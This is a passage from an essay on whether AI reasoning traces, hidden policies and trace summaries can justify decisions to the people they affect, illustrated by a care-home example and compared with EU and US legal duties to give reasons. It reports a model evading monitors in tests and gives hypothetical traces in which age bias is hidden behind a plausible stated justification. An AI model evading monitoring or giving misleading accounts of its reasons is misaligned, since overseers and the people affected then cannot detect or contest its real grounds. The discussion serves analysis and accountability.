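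But the Spec does not record "every internal policy distinction". OpenAI describes much of the writing as translation, in which staff make existing work on behaviour and safety simpler and more accessible. A model that learned OpenAI's detailed safety policies through deliberative alignment could cite a distinction that the public Spec leaves out.

The Spec also doesn't cover the whole product. OpenAI's separate usage policies set out how people should use its services, and monitoring and enforcement systems operate around the model, so someone who loses access to a service may not find the reason in the Spec. The Spec describes intended behaviour, usually zero to three months ahead, so a model may not yet follow the published rule.

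Businesses that build on a model add their own rules. OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise doesn't cover instructions that a care home writes for a system built on an OpenAI model, and a resident can't read those instructions unless the home publishes them.

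Keeping only the detail private can still go wrong. Fuller wrote that under the Nazis, unpublished instructions to officials could impose an outrageous interpretation on any published law, so in a sense the meaning of every law was secret. The care home could do something similar on a small scale. If its staff guidance lowered the threshold from 70 to 10, the system would call a nurse about almost any discomfort, while the rule on the noticeboard would still say "serious harm".

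### When nobody can find the cited rule

A model may also cite a rule that isn't in its policy, a risk that OpenAI acknowledges for gpt-oss-safeguard. Suppose the resident hears that "residents over 90 may not delay pain relief" and can't find this rule anywhere. If the home publishes its whole policy, he has good evidence that the model invented the rule or garbled a real one. But if the home keeps some rules internal, he learns very little from his search, because he wouldn't find a real internal rule either.

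If the rule is supposed to come from the home's policy, the nurse can look it up. But if the model's output repeats a developer's policy learned in training, she may have no text to check it against. Then only the developer can say whether the rule is real, and the home can't properly defend a decision it made with its own system.

Invented policies are hard to notice because a reference to policy sounds like a reason to stop arguing. If a trace includes the claim that the resident's pain will be severe, he may well reply that he has had worse. He can't dispute a rule he can't read from experience in this way, so an invented rule may go unchallenged for longer than an invented fact.

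### Can an unpublished rule justify a decision to the person it affects?

The argument that it can't runs as follows:

1. To justify a decision to someone is to give them grounds that they can assess.
2. If the ground is that a rule requires the decision, assessing it involves finding out whether the rule exists, whether it covers the case and whether it is a reasonable rule.
3. Someone who can't read the rule can't find out these things.
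4. Therefore, citing an unpublished rule doesn't justify the decision to that person.

The argument is about justifying a decision *to* someone, which takes more than showing that it was right. The nurse can show that it was right using the policy and the doctor's note. The resident might reasonably trust her judgement, but her reassurance doesn't give him grounds he can assess.

The third premise is too strong. If the system tells the resident the rule, he can judge whether it is reasonable and whether his pain is serious, but he can't confirm that the home adopted it or see what the system left out. Suppose the policy has an exception for residents who have already discussed the matter with their doctor. The resident who wants to stay alert for his daughter's visit qualifies, but he won't know to claim the exception if the trace doesn't mention it. So the argument shows only that a stated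 but unpublished rule provides an incomplete justification.

Many decisions also don't need a rule to justify them. If we delete the policy, the man will still be in severe pain tonight, and that still counts in favour of calling a nurse. The system can tell him this without citing any rule.

A threshold is different because nothing about pain makes 70 the right cut-off rather than 68. If the resident's expected score is 71 and his neighbour's is 69, the difference in pain hardly explains why only one of them gets a nurse. The home can justify treating them differently if it chose a reasonable number in advance and applies it to everyone. Somebody has to know the number to assess that justification, but thresholds are the sort of detail that institutions most often want to keep private.

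### The case for secrecy

Some rules stop working when people know them. A police force can't announce the date of a raid, and a developer that published exactly what its safeguards look for would help people write requests that get past them. The Scholars Strategy Network similarly says that disclosing secret surveillance law might let bad actors evade detection. A rule can also contain dangerous information, since a precise list of which steps in making a chemical weapon a model must never discuss would tell readers which steps matter.

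Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, gave a different reason for secrecy. He thought that some exceptions to moral rules do good only while they stay rare. If people openly accepted that lying is sometimes right, they might stretch the exception or lose their aversion to lying. The care home might worry that if residents knew about the exception for prior choices, some would claim conversations with doctors that never took place. But the home can check with the doctor, so it has little need for secrecy. Sidgwick also thought that the case for secrecy should itself stay fairly secret, which would leave residents unable to ask whether the home had hidden rules.

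Benjamin (2017), in *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, quotes Fuller as allowing that the details of a law funding research into a new weapon might have to stay secret. But Fuller could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime or changed the requirements for a valid will. People need to know those requirements to make their wishes count. The resident likewise needs to know what makes a refusal competent and how to record a choice in advance, so the home should publish those rules even if it keeps other details private.

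Benjamin thinks Fuller's picture of secrecy as a rare necessity is out of date. She separates direct secrecy, in which a government withholds information, from indirect secrecy, in which it never extends its openness rules to an activity, such as public work done by private contractors. A policy in a care system's prompt could easily be secret in this indirect way. If nobody at the home decided to hide it, the arguments about evasion don't justify its secrecy.

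#### Public principles and private details

One compromise is to publish the principle and keep the dangerous details private. The police can say that they carry out surprise raids without giving the dates. David Luban, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that a principle is more likely to survive publicity the more generally it is phrased. But this also makes the compromise easy to abuse. A resident can be told that "the system calls a nurse when our criteria are met" without learning what the criteria are.

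The published principle therefore has to be specific enough to rule some things out. A reader of the care home's rule would consider a threshold of 60 or 80 possible but would be astonished by 10. Somebody who can see the private number has to check that it stays within the range such a reader would expect.

Secrecy also protects thresholds less well than it seems to. Someone who can submit invented cases to the care system can start with a pain score of 50, see whether the system calls a nurse, and keep halving the remaining range. If the threshold is fixed and the answers are consistent, this finds the exact number on a 100-point scale in about seven tries. Random variation in a model's answers would mean repeating each case, and a developer can block accounts that probe its system, but a determined attacker can make many attempts, while the resident has only one decision to go on. Hiding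 a threshold can therefore keep it from the people it affects more effectively than from the people it is meant to stop. This doesn't apply in the same way to a rule that names a hazard, because an attacker must already know something about the hazard to know what to ask.

### Reasons given in secret

Reasons can do some good even when outsiders never see them. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks examines classified US national security decisions, for which officials often write reasons that only other officials read. She compares this practice with giving no reasons, and accepts that public reasons are almost always better.

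She argues that having to write reasons makes officials slow down, gather information and face criticism from colleagues. Written reasons also constrain later decisions. If a military chief gives secret reasons for releasing one detainee, officials who read them will expect a similar result in a similar case, and may object or even leak the story if he later reasons the opposite way. Written reasons also leave a record that courts, Congress or the public may eventually see.

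Some of this carries over to a model that cites an internal policy. Writing a trace can improve the answer, and the home can examine a log of traces after a complaint. The constraint on later decisions carries over less well, because it depends on colleagues who remember the earlier reasons and care about inconsistency. If a model cited the resident's pain yesterday and cites his doubtful refusal today, nothing holds it to the earlier reason unless the home assigns someone to compare the traces.

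Deeks acknowledges that insiders who can read secret reasons can be a poor substitute for the public. After the September 11 attacks, government lawyers wrote secret memos approving harsh interrogation techniques, and other officials relied on them for several years. Secret reasons can also give the public false comfort, since outsiders can't tell whether officials reasoned carefully or just repeated phrases from a statute. In the weakest cases, which she calls "multiple choice" reason-giving, an official can justify classifying a document by citing only "section 1.4(b)".

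A trace that reads "this falls under the illicit behaviour policy, so I should refuse" is close to that last kind. It would have passed OpenAI's test of whether traces referred to the right policy. An insider learns from it which category the model chose, but not why the request belongs there.

### Publication, audit or a statement with each decision

A developer or care home has three main ways to make up for a policy that outsiders can't read.

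| Remedy | What the resident gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the policy | He can look up the rule and its exceptions, even before a decision | Detail may help people evade safeguards |
| Show the policy to an auditor | Someone independent checks the hidden rules | He has to trust the auditor and can't argue his own case |
| State the rule's substance with each decision | He can dispute how it applies to him | The statement may be wrong or leave out an exception |

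Publishing the policy is the best remedy where evasion does little harm, as in the care home. The published text needs a version history, because policies change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an 18 August update to the Model Spec that, among other things, clarified how models should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance. Someone who disputes a decision from July needs the earlier text, and preferably a record of which version the model was trained on.

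An auditor is more useful for rules that name hazards or give exact thresholds. The auditor can compare the private guidance with the public principle and check that the rules cited in traces exist. Deeks's examples suggest that the auditor should be independent enough to object and have colleagues who don't all think alike. Even then, the audit covers only the policy and a sample of decisions, which may not include the resident's own case.

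A statement with each decision gives him information about his own case. It is safest to have ordinary software copy the relevant passage from the stored policy, because a model reciting the rule from memory may garble it. The model would still choose which passage to cite, and could choose one that had nothing to do with its decision.

Stating the reason for a decision can sometimes reveal the information the decision is meant to protect. American agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists when admitting its existence would do this. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. A model that refuses a chemistry question may face the same difficulty, since identifying the dangerous step would answer part of the question. The developer can still publish the general rule that its models sometimes withhold their reasons, and explain when. The care home can't justify withholding its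 reasons this way, because the resident already knows about his own pain.

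## When products hide or summarize the trace

If the care home publishes its policy, the resident can check any rule the system cites. But he may never see the trace containing the citation, and the home may not have that trace either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the original text of their commercial models' traces. Programmers get either a trace summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version, or nothing.

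### What developers show

OpenAI hid the trace when it released o1 in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives several reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the trace for signs of problems such as a model manipulating its user. That would work only if the model could write its thoughts "in unaltered form", so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with policies or to please users. It also didn't want users to see an unaligned trace directly. The other reasons were user experience and competitive advantage.

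OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It also showed a model-generated summary of the trace. Willison reports in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that programmers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see.

Describing the thoughts as unaltered doesn't fit well with deliberative alignment. OpenAI hid the traces from the judge during reinforcement learning, but it had already fine-tuned the model on traces that cited its safety policies. So when o1 wrote about policy, it was partly reproducing what OpenAI had trained it to write.

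Programmers now have these options:

| Models | Default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | No trace | Summary |
| Newer Claude models | No trace | Summary |
| Google's Gemini 3 and 2.5 models | No trace | Summary |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models | Full trace, for whoever runs the model | |

The entry for OpenAI's hosted models comes from *Reasoning models*, the company's guide for GPT-5.5. In one of its sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so someone who reads only the answer sees about 14% of what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for hiding the trace and doesn't repeat the company's 2024 point about competitive advantage.

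Anthropic and Google used to show more of their models' reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* described Claude 4 models as returning a summary of their thinking. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview returned no thinking text unless the programmer asked for it, and Anthropic's *Thinking* now lists this as the default for all the company's newer models. No setting returns the original thinking text. In January 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, programmers could ask for the model's thoughts. Google now offers summaries instead.

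Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", and that leaving them out makes answers start sooner. It doesn't say what the misuse is, but one likely example is a competitor training its own model on the traces. Preventing that would be a sound commercial reason to summarize them, but it has nothing to do with the resident.

Open models are different because anyone who runs one can read the whole trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the raw trace to other software, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". DeepSeek-R1 and the other open models in Young's experiments also expose their traces. OpenRouter connects programmers to many companies' models, and its *Reasoning Tokens* reports that most providers return reasoning tokens, with OpenAI's o-series as an exception.

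These settings are for programmers, and the companies' own chat apps may display something else. The care home's choices also affect what the resident sees. If the home builds its system on Claude and keeps the default setting, there is no summary for anyone to read.

### How a summary is made

With Claude, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The model writes its full trace and then its answer.
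2. A different model condenses the trace, if the programmer has asked for a summary.
3. The program receives the answer, the summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace.
4. If the conversation continues, the program sends the encrypted copy back, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can carry on from its earlier reasoning.

So the trace may pass through the care home's computers many times without anyone there being able to read it. Anthropic also says the thinking model never receives the summary. If the resident replies, "You wrote that my pain would be severe," he is quoting a summary that the thinking model didn't write and hasn't seen.

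Readers can easily mistake a summary for the original trace. In a sample from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary is written in the first person, with nothing in the wording to mark it as condensed, and describes wanting to add a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct answer.

Sometimes the API returns no summary. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes OpenAI's internal position and says missing summaries are known and expected for o3 under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. A care system that can message a nurse would be using tools. Google's *Gemini の思考* says some kinds of thought content, such as images, may also have no text summary.

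### How a summary can lose the reason

Suppose the care system writes this trace:

> The policy is to respect a competent resident's refusal but notify a nurse if missing the dose is likely to cause serious harm. The doctor expects a lot of pain, but the resident has coped with bad nights before, so the harm may not be serious. He is 91, though, and people that age often can't judge what is good for them. I'll give his refusal less weight and notify the nurse.

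Suppose also that the trace is faithful and his age did decide the case. Here are two possible summaries:

> I considered the resident's refusal and the home's policy and decided to notify the nurse.

> I weighed the resident's refusal against his doctor's warning. The policy calls for a nurse when serious harm is likely, so I'm notifying her.

The first summary gives the verdict without the reason, but at least the nurse can tell that a reason is missing. The second is worse, although almost everything in it has some basis in the trace. The only false part is the word "so", which presents the policy as the reason for the call. The summary also leaves out the doubt about whether the pain was serious. The trace showed what led to the decision but didn't justify it. The summary replaces that explanation with a justification that didn't lead to the decision, so an engineer who read only the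 summary would find nothing to fix.

A summary can leave out a remark about age without any intent to conceal it, because in a trace of several thousand words one such remark looks like a digression, while the policy and the doctor's warning look like the main points. A summary can also correct a misquoted rule. If the trace had "unless serious harm is likely" where the policy has "but notify a nurse", the summarizing model might produce the correct version, and the nurse wouldn't know that the original model had reasoned from the wrong rule.

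A summary therefore adds a second gap to the one between the trace and the decision. For any influence on the decision,

share of cases in which the reader learns of it = share in which the trace reports it × share of those in which the summary keeps it

If the trace mentions the resident's age in 70% of the cases where age decided the outcome, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the reader sees age mentioned in only 56% of the cases. A summary that kept every mention would raise that figure only to 70%.

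Outsiders can't easily measure the second share, because they would need to compare the summaries with the original traces, which the companies that summarize don't release. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking but gives no error rate. Researchers who study closed models, like the *MoReBench* team, often have only the summaries. Someone could use a second model to summarize an open model's traces and count the grounds that disappear, but the result would apply only to that summarizing model.

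Young's comparison of traces with answers gives some indirect evidence about OpenAI's plan to have the model repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Young found that the share of influential hints that appeared only in the trace was 72.2% when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier choice, 62.7% when it came from unauthorized access to the answer key, and 38.7% when it was a professor's opinion. The share also varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A misleading hint isn't a useful idea, so OpenAI's plan could work as intended and still leave such hints out of the answer. But they are the influences that someone disputing a decision would most want to know about. A summarizing model might disclose more of them than the answers did, because its task is to condense the trace rather than answer the question.

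### Candid or presentable

A reasonable argument for keeping traces from users is that it may help monitors detect prejudice. If the home's residents could read the traces, the remark about 91-year-olds would lead to complaints, and the developer would have a good reason to train such remarks away. If the training only stopped the model from writing them down, nobody, including the developer, could find the prejudice by reading the traces. If only monitors read the traces, the developer has less reason to remove such remarks, so monitors are more likely to catch them, but the resident doesn't get the reasons.

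The argument is weakest where it moves from showing traces to training them. A developer can publish traces without grading them. OpenAI releases gpt-oss with its full traces visible, and it said it had not directly optimized the traces of gpt-oss-safeguard. The conflict therefore comes from commercial pressure, which is real but can be resisted.

Hiding the trace from users doesn't guarantee that it stays candid, either. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, automated graders accidentally saw the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this bad news but mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI's September 2026 advice to keep traces from graders is meant to stop models from evading monitoring, according to The Indian Express. The advice doesn't cover deployment, so it doesn't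 settle what users should see.

#### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model whose trace includes its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing the plan down. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This difficulty helps monitoring because it makes it hard for a model to keep anything, including a plan to cheat, out of its trace.

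Six months later, the findings were less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is still a core goal, but that auditors will need methods beyond reading the trace.

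The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. It doesn't show that Astra's traces about a resident's medicine are less faithful than Sol's. But it weakens the case for hiding traces, which is that users go without the reasons so that monitors can see them unaltered. Several OpenAI researchers had warned that this access might not last, in a 2025 paper they co-wrote that called monitoring the trace valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

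A model's design may reduce how much of its reasoning appears in the trace. Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that run the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes any text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. If later models do most of their reasoning without text, showing users the full trace wouldn't tell them much.

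### A justification written for the reader

The care system could instead write a third text, addressed to the resident, while the trace stays private. The system might tell him that his doctor expects severe pain tonight, quote the policy's sentence about serious harm, and add that a choice he has already discussed with his doctor could change the decision. A trace contains false starts and isn't written for him, and a summary omits whatever the trace left out. Developers could train the system to make this text clear and complete without grading the trace.

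Claude already writes something a little like this. During long tasks, Anthropic's newer models can write short progress updates for the person watching, covering what the model has found and what it will do next. These updates show that a model can keep its reasoning separate from what it tells people. But they describe progress rather than defend decisions, the model can skip them, and the programmer receives only a summary of each one.

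The care home would also have to word its request carefully, because on several current models Anthropic may refuse a request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer. Asking which facts and rules support a decision is a different request, and the home has good reason to make it.

The resident risks getting a polished defence of a decision made on other grounds, since models' reasons often change between the trace and a later justification. Keeping the two texts separate doesn't fully protect the trace, because rewarding the justification also reinforces the trace before it, so training for presentable justifications could gradually make the traces presentable too.

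One remedy is to check the justification against the trace. A person or program with access to both would look for grounds that appear in the trace but not in the letter to the resident. In the example, the checker would find the remark about the resident's age and hold back the letter. Hase and Potts's training method might also work on the justification, by rewarding the model when a reader of the letter could predict what the system would do for a 60-year-old with the same doctor's note.

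I think a text like this would help the resident judge whether the call to the nurse was right better than a trace or a summary would, because he can compare it with the policy and his own circumstances. As an account of what caused the call, it is reliable only to the extent that someone has checked it. With a closed model, the home can't check it because only the developer can read the trace. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to some internal resources in November 2026, but their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not decisions about particular people. A home that runs an open model can keep every trace and compare it with what the resident was told. If his age influenced the decision but neither text mentions it, the home will find out only by running his case again with a different age.

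## What legal duties to give reasons require

Some decision-makers have a legal duty to give reasons, which means they must tell the person a decision concerns the grounds for it. These duties mostly bind public authorities, lenders, online platforms and organizations that automate serious decisions, so the care home can probably decide for itself what to tell the resident about the call to the nurse. Suppose instead that the resident asks a public authority to pay for a nurse to visit him at night, and the authority uses a language model to refuse him.

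### What the duty is for

Having to write reasons makes people decide more carefully. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, describe a judge who begins with a snap judgement and a fuzzy understanding of a statute. When she writes the opinion, she goes back to the statute and may change her mind.

Reasons also help the person decide whether to appeal. If the resident learns that the authority thinks his care home can give him painkillers at night, he can reply that nobody on the night shift is allowed to give them. Reasons show him that somebody considered his request, which matters even if he loses, and they let a court check that the authority stayed within the law.

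An invented reason serves these purposes badly. The resident could spend months disproving a ground that played no part in the refusal, and the authority could then refuse him again on the real one. A court would also be reviewing the invented ground instead of the real one.

### Duties in European law

#### Decisions by EU institutions

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons they are based on. Under the case law, the statement must make the institution's reasoning clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. It doesn't have to answer every argument, and it can be brief when the institution is following a settled practice.

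The person affected by a decision should normally receive the reasons with it. An institution that gave none usually can't fix the omission by explaining itself in court. EU courts treat whether the reasons were adequate separately from whether they were correct. A clear statement of reasons can therefore fulfil the duty even if the decision is wrong, and the person then has to challenge the decision itself.

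Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions and bodies. A national authority that refuses a night nurse is mostly bound by national law, which often has similar rules. German authorities must give the main factual and legal grounds for written decisions, and Danish law also requires the explanation to be truthful.

*Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the EU duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when AI informs a decision but leaves several points unclear. The paper also concludes that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time, filled the gaps. The EU's highest court has since clarified what data protection law requires.

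#### Automated decisions about personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Its only explanation of the assessment was that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

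The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain how it had reached the real result, so a plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, so an authority couldn't fulfil the duty by sending the resident a reasoning trace several thousand words long. A presentable summary could also fail if it left out what the system actually applied. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. Researchers do much the same when they change a resident's age and rerun his case.

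Checking the explanation is harder. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving the customer the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could verify her own score. The Court didn't order this. If a company thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Member states can't adopt a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. A developer or authority therefore couldn't settle the question of access just by calling a policy or a trace confidential.

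This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still be covered if an official signs whatever the system recommends, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

#### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organization using the system, rather than its developer, must provide the explanation. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. It applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful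 to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

It's less clear when people can start using this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act after technical standards and national enforcement bodies fell behind schedule. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but its main rules on Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide, *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), also describes the general date as unchanged.

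Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so it appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in that chapter. An authority could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027, so the resident would be unwise to base his case on it alone before then.

#### Removing posts and suspending accounts

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to companies that host users' content, such as social networks and game forums. If a forum uses a model to remove a post, it must normally send the user a statement explaining which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. If the forum removed the post for breaking its own terms, it must also identify the term and explain why the post broke it.

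A trace that cites a platform's policy already contains much of what a legal duty to give reasons requires, and the user can look up the rule because the platform's terms are public. If the model cited a distinction found only in internal guidance, the platform would still have to connect the removal of content to a term the user had accepted.

### When an American lender refuses credit

United States law is unusually exact about the reasons lenders must give. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must provide the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing the lender's internal standards or policies isn't enough, nor is saying that the applicant's score was too low. A trace that read "this application falls outside our lending policy" would therefore not meet the notice requirement,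 even if it were accurate.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If a scoring system marks someone down for the age of their car, the notice must include this, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain why the factor counted, so the duty requires an explanation but not a justification. It comes close to the completeness that Barez and colleagues want from a trace.

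The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms are not exempt from the duty to give accurate reasons. It added that lenders who use after-the-fact methods to explain a model must be able to confirm that the explanations are accurate. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty doesn't depend on guidance because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

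### Grounds supplied after the decision

American agencies face a more general rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A utility company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. While the SEC was considering the plan, the company's managers bought shares that stood to gain value. The SEC refused to let them profit because it read earlier court decisions as forbidding such purchases by people in positions of trust.

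The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the SEC's order. The SEC then argued that its experience with reorganizations justified the same result. The Court refused to uphold the order for that reason, because the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order. A court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it decided.

This was partly because Congress had given the choice to the SEC, and a court that upheld the order for a new reason would have been making the choice itself. An appeals court reviewing a trial judge, by contrast, can uphold a correct result that she reached for the wrong reason. Babic and colleagues' argument that justifications needn't reveal causes would have been harder to make about an agency than about an appeals court.

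The managers gained little from their victory. The SEC made the same decision again, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. But the SEC had to adopt the new reason officially, and the managers could then contest it.

The rule also applies to explanations that an agency's leaders write later. In 2020, the Court reviewed the government's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. Nine months after the decision, a new head of the department had written a memo defending it. The Court would have considered a fuller account of the original reasons, but it refused to consider new ones. If the authority waited for the resident to appeal and only then had its model explain the refusal, the explanation could also contain new reasons, since models often give different reasons when they write them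 after a decision.

#### Contrived reasons

The *Chenery* rule doesn't exclude a reason that an agency invents before it announces its decision. The Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the record showed he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department willing to request it.

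The Court thought the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported adding the question. Even so, a 5–4 majority sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law requires agencies to offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The government dropped the question a few weeks later.

EU law has a similar ground of challenge called misuse of powers. A court can annul a measure if objective and consistent evidence shows that its main purpose differed from the stated one, though claimants rarely prove this.

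#### How close these rules come to faithfulness

*Chenery* and the census case are the nearest counterpart to faithfulness in general administrative law, because under both a good argument for a decision isn't enough. The SEC won with its second argument four years later, and the census question might have been defensible on the evidence. The Andersons similarly wanted more from a machine than a good argument for its decision.

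But under *Chenery*, a court compares the reasons an agency gave when it decided with the defence it offers later. The resident's authority could pass that test by repeating the trace word for word in court, even if the trace had nothing to do with the refusal. Only the pretext rule requires comparing the stated reason with what actually drove the decision, and American courts seldom make that comparison. They normally rely on the official record and require a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning officials about their thinking.

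The law also allows reasons to be incomplete, which a faithfulness standard would not. In the census case, the Court accepted that officials have political preferences and that an agency's unstated reasons don't by themselves invalidate its stated ones.

Courts hold back from questioning officials about their decisions partly out of respect for another branch of government, and partly because officials might discuss decisions less candidly if they expected to testify about them. People can rerun a model hundreds of times with a different age in the input without questioning anyone. OpenAI's case for hiding traces raises a similar worry about candour, but that worry applies more to reading traces than to testing decisions. I think courts therefore have a much weaker case for leaving a model's reasons unexamined. They also have less basis for presuming that those reasons are honest, because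 traces often omit what influenced the answer.

### The duties compared

| Source of the duty | Who owes reasons to whom | Required content | Must they be the actual grounds? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 41, and Treaty, Article 296 | EU institutions, to the person concerned | The main facts and legal grounds | Yes, but courts mostly review the text | A court can annul the decision |
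| GDPR, Article 15 | The organization controlling the data, to the person it describes | The procedure and principles behind an automated result | Yes, those "actually applied" | Complaint to a regulator, court order or compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The user of a listed high-risk system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | Complaint to a regulator |
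| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting company, to the user it restricts | The facts, the rule and its application, any automation, and ways to appeal | Yes, the facts and rule relied on | Complaint to the company, an outside dispute body or a court |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons | Yes, the factors actually considered or scored | Damages |
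| US administrative law | A federal agency, to those affected and the courts | A rational connection between the facts and the choice | Courts hold the agency to its stated ground and can reject a contrived one | A court can set the decision aside, and the agency can decide again |

#### One refusal under these standards

Suppose the authority's published policy is to fund night visits when serious harm is likely without them, and the model writes this trace about the resident:

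> The policy funds night visits when serious harm is likely without them. The applicant's doctor reports severe pain on most nights. Staff at his care home can give him painkillers, so serious harm is unlikely. I recommend refusing the application.

An official copies the first three sentences into a letter, adds the refusal and signs it. She doesn't know that the model recommends refusal more often for older applicants. It recommends refusal 80 times in 100 runs of this file, but only 30 times when someone changes the resident's age to 60.

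The letter would do well under standards that look mainly at the text. It states the rule, the relevant facts and the connection between them, so a court applying the EU institutions' duty to give reasons would probably find it adequate. It would also satisfy *Chenery* if the authority defended the refusal on the same ground. Under Article 86 it would also need to explain the model's role.

The letter would do badly under standards that require the actual grounds for a decision. If Regulation B covered nursing care, the letter would be unlawful because it does not mention age. Under the GDPR, if the official's signature was only a formality, the resident could ask which of his personal data the system had used and how different data would have changed the result. An honest answer would reveal the effect of his age.

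These rates are evidence about his own case, although the authority might reply that nobody can tell whether age mattered in it. At most 30 of the 80 refusals would also have happened if he had been 60, so at least 50, or 62.5%, depended on his age. If his refusal was a typical run, it more likely than not depended on his age too. "More likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in American and English civil cases, although courts can be wary of deciding an individual case on statistics alone.

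The pretext rule might still not help him, because the official had no hidden motive and sincerely believed that the home could manage his pain. If she made the decision, her reasons are what count, and the letter may have stated them exactly. But if she only signed the letter, the model effectively made the decision, and the letter left out what the decision was based on.

### Can an official adopt a machine's reasons?

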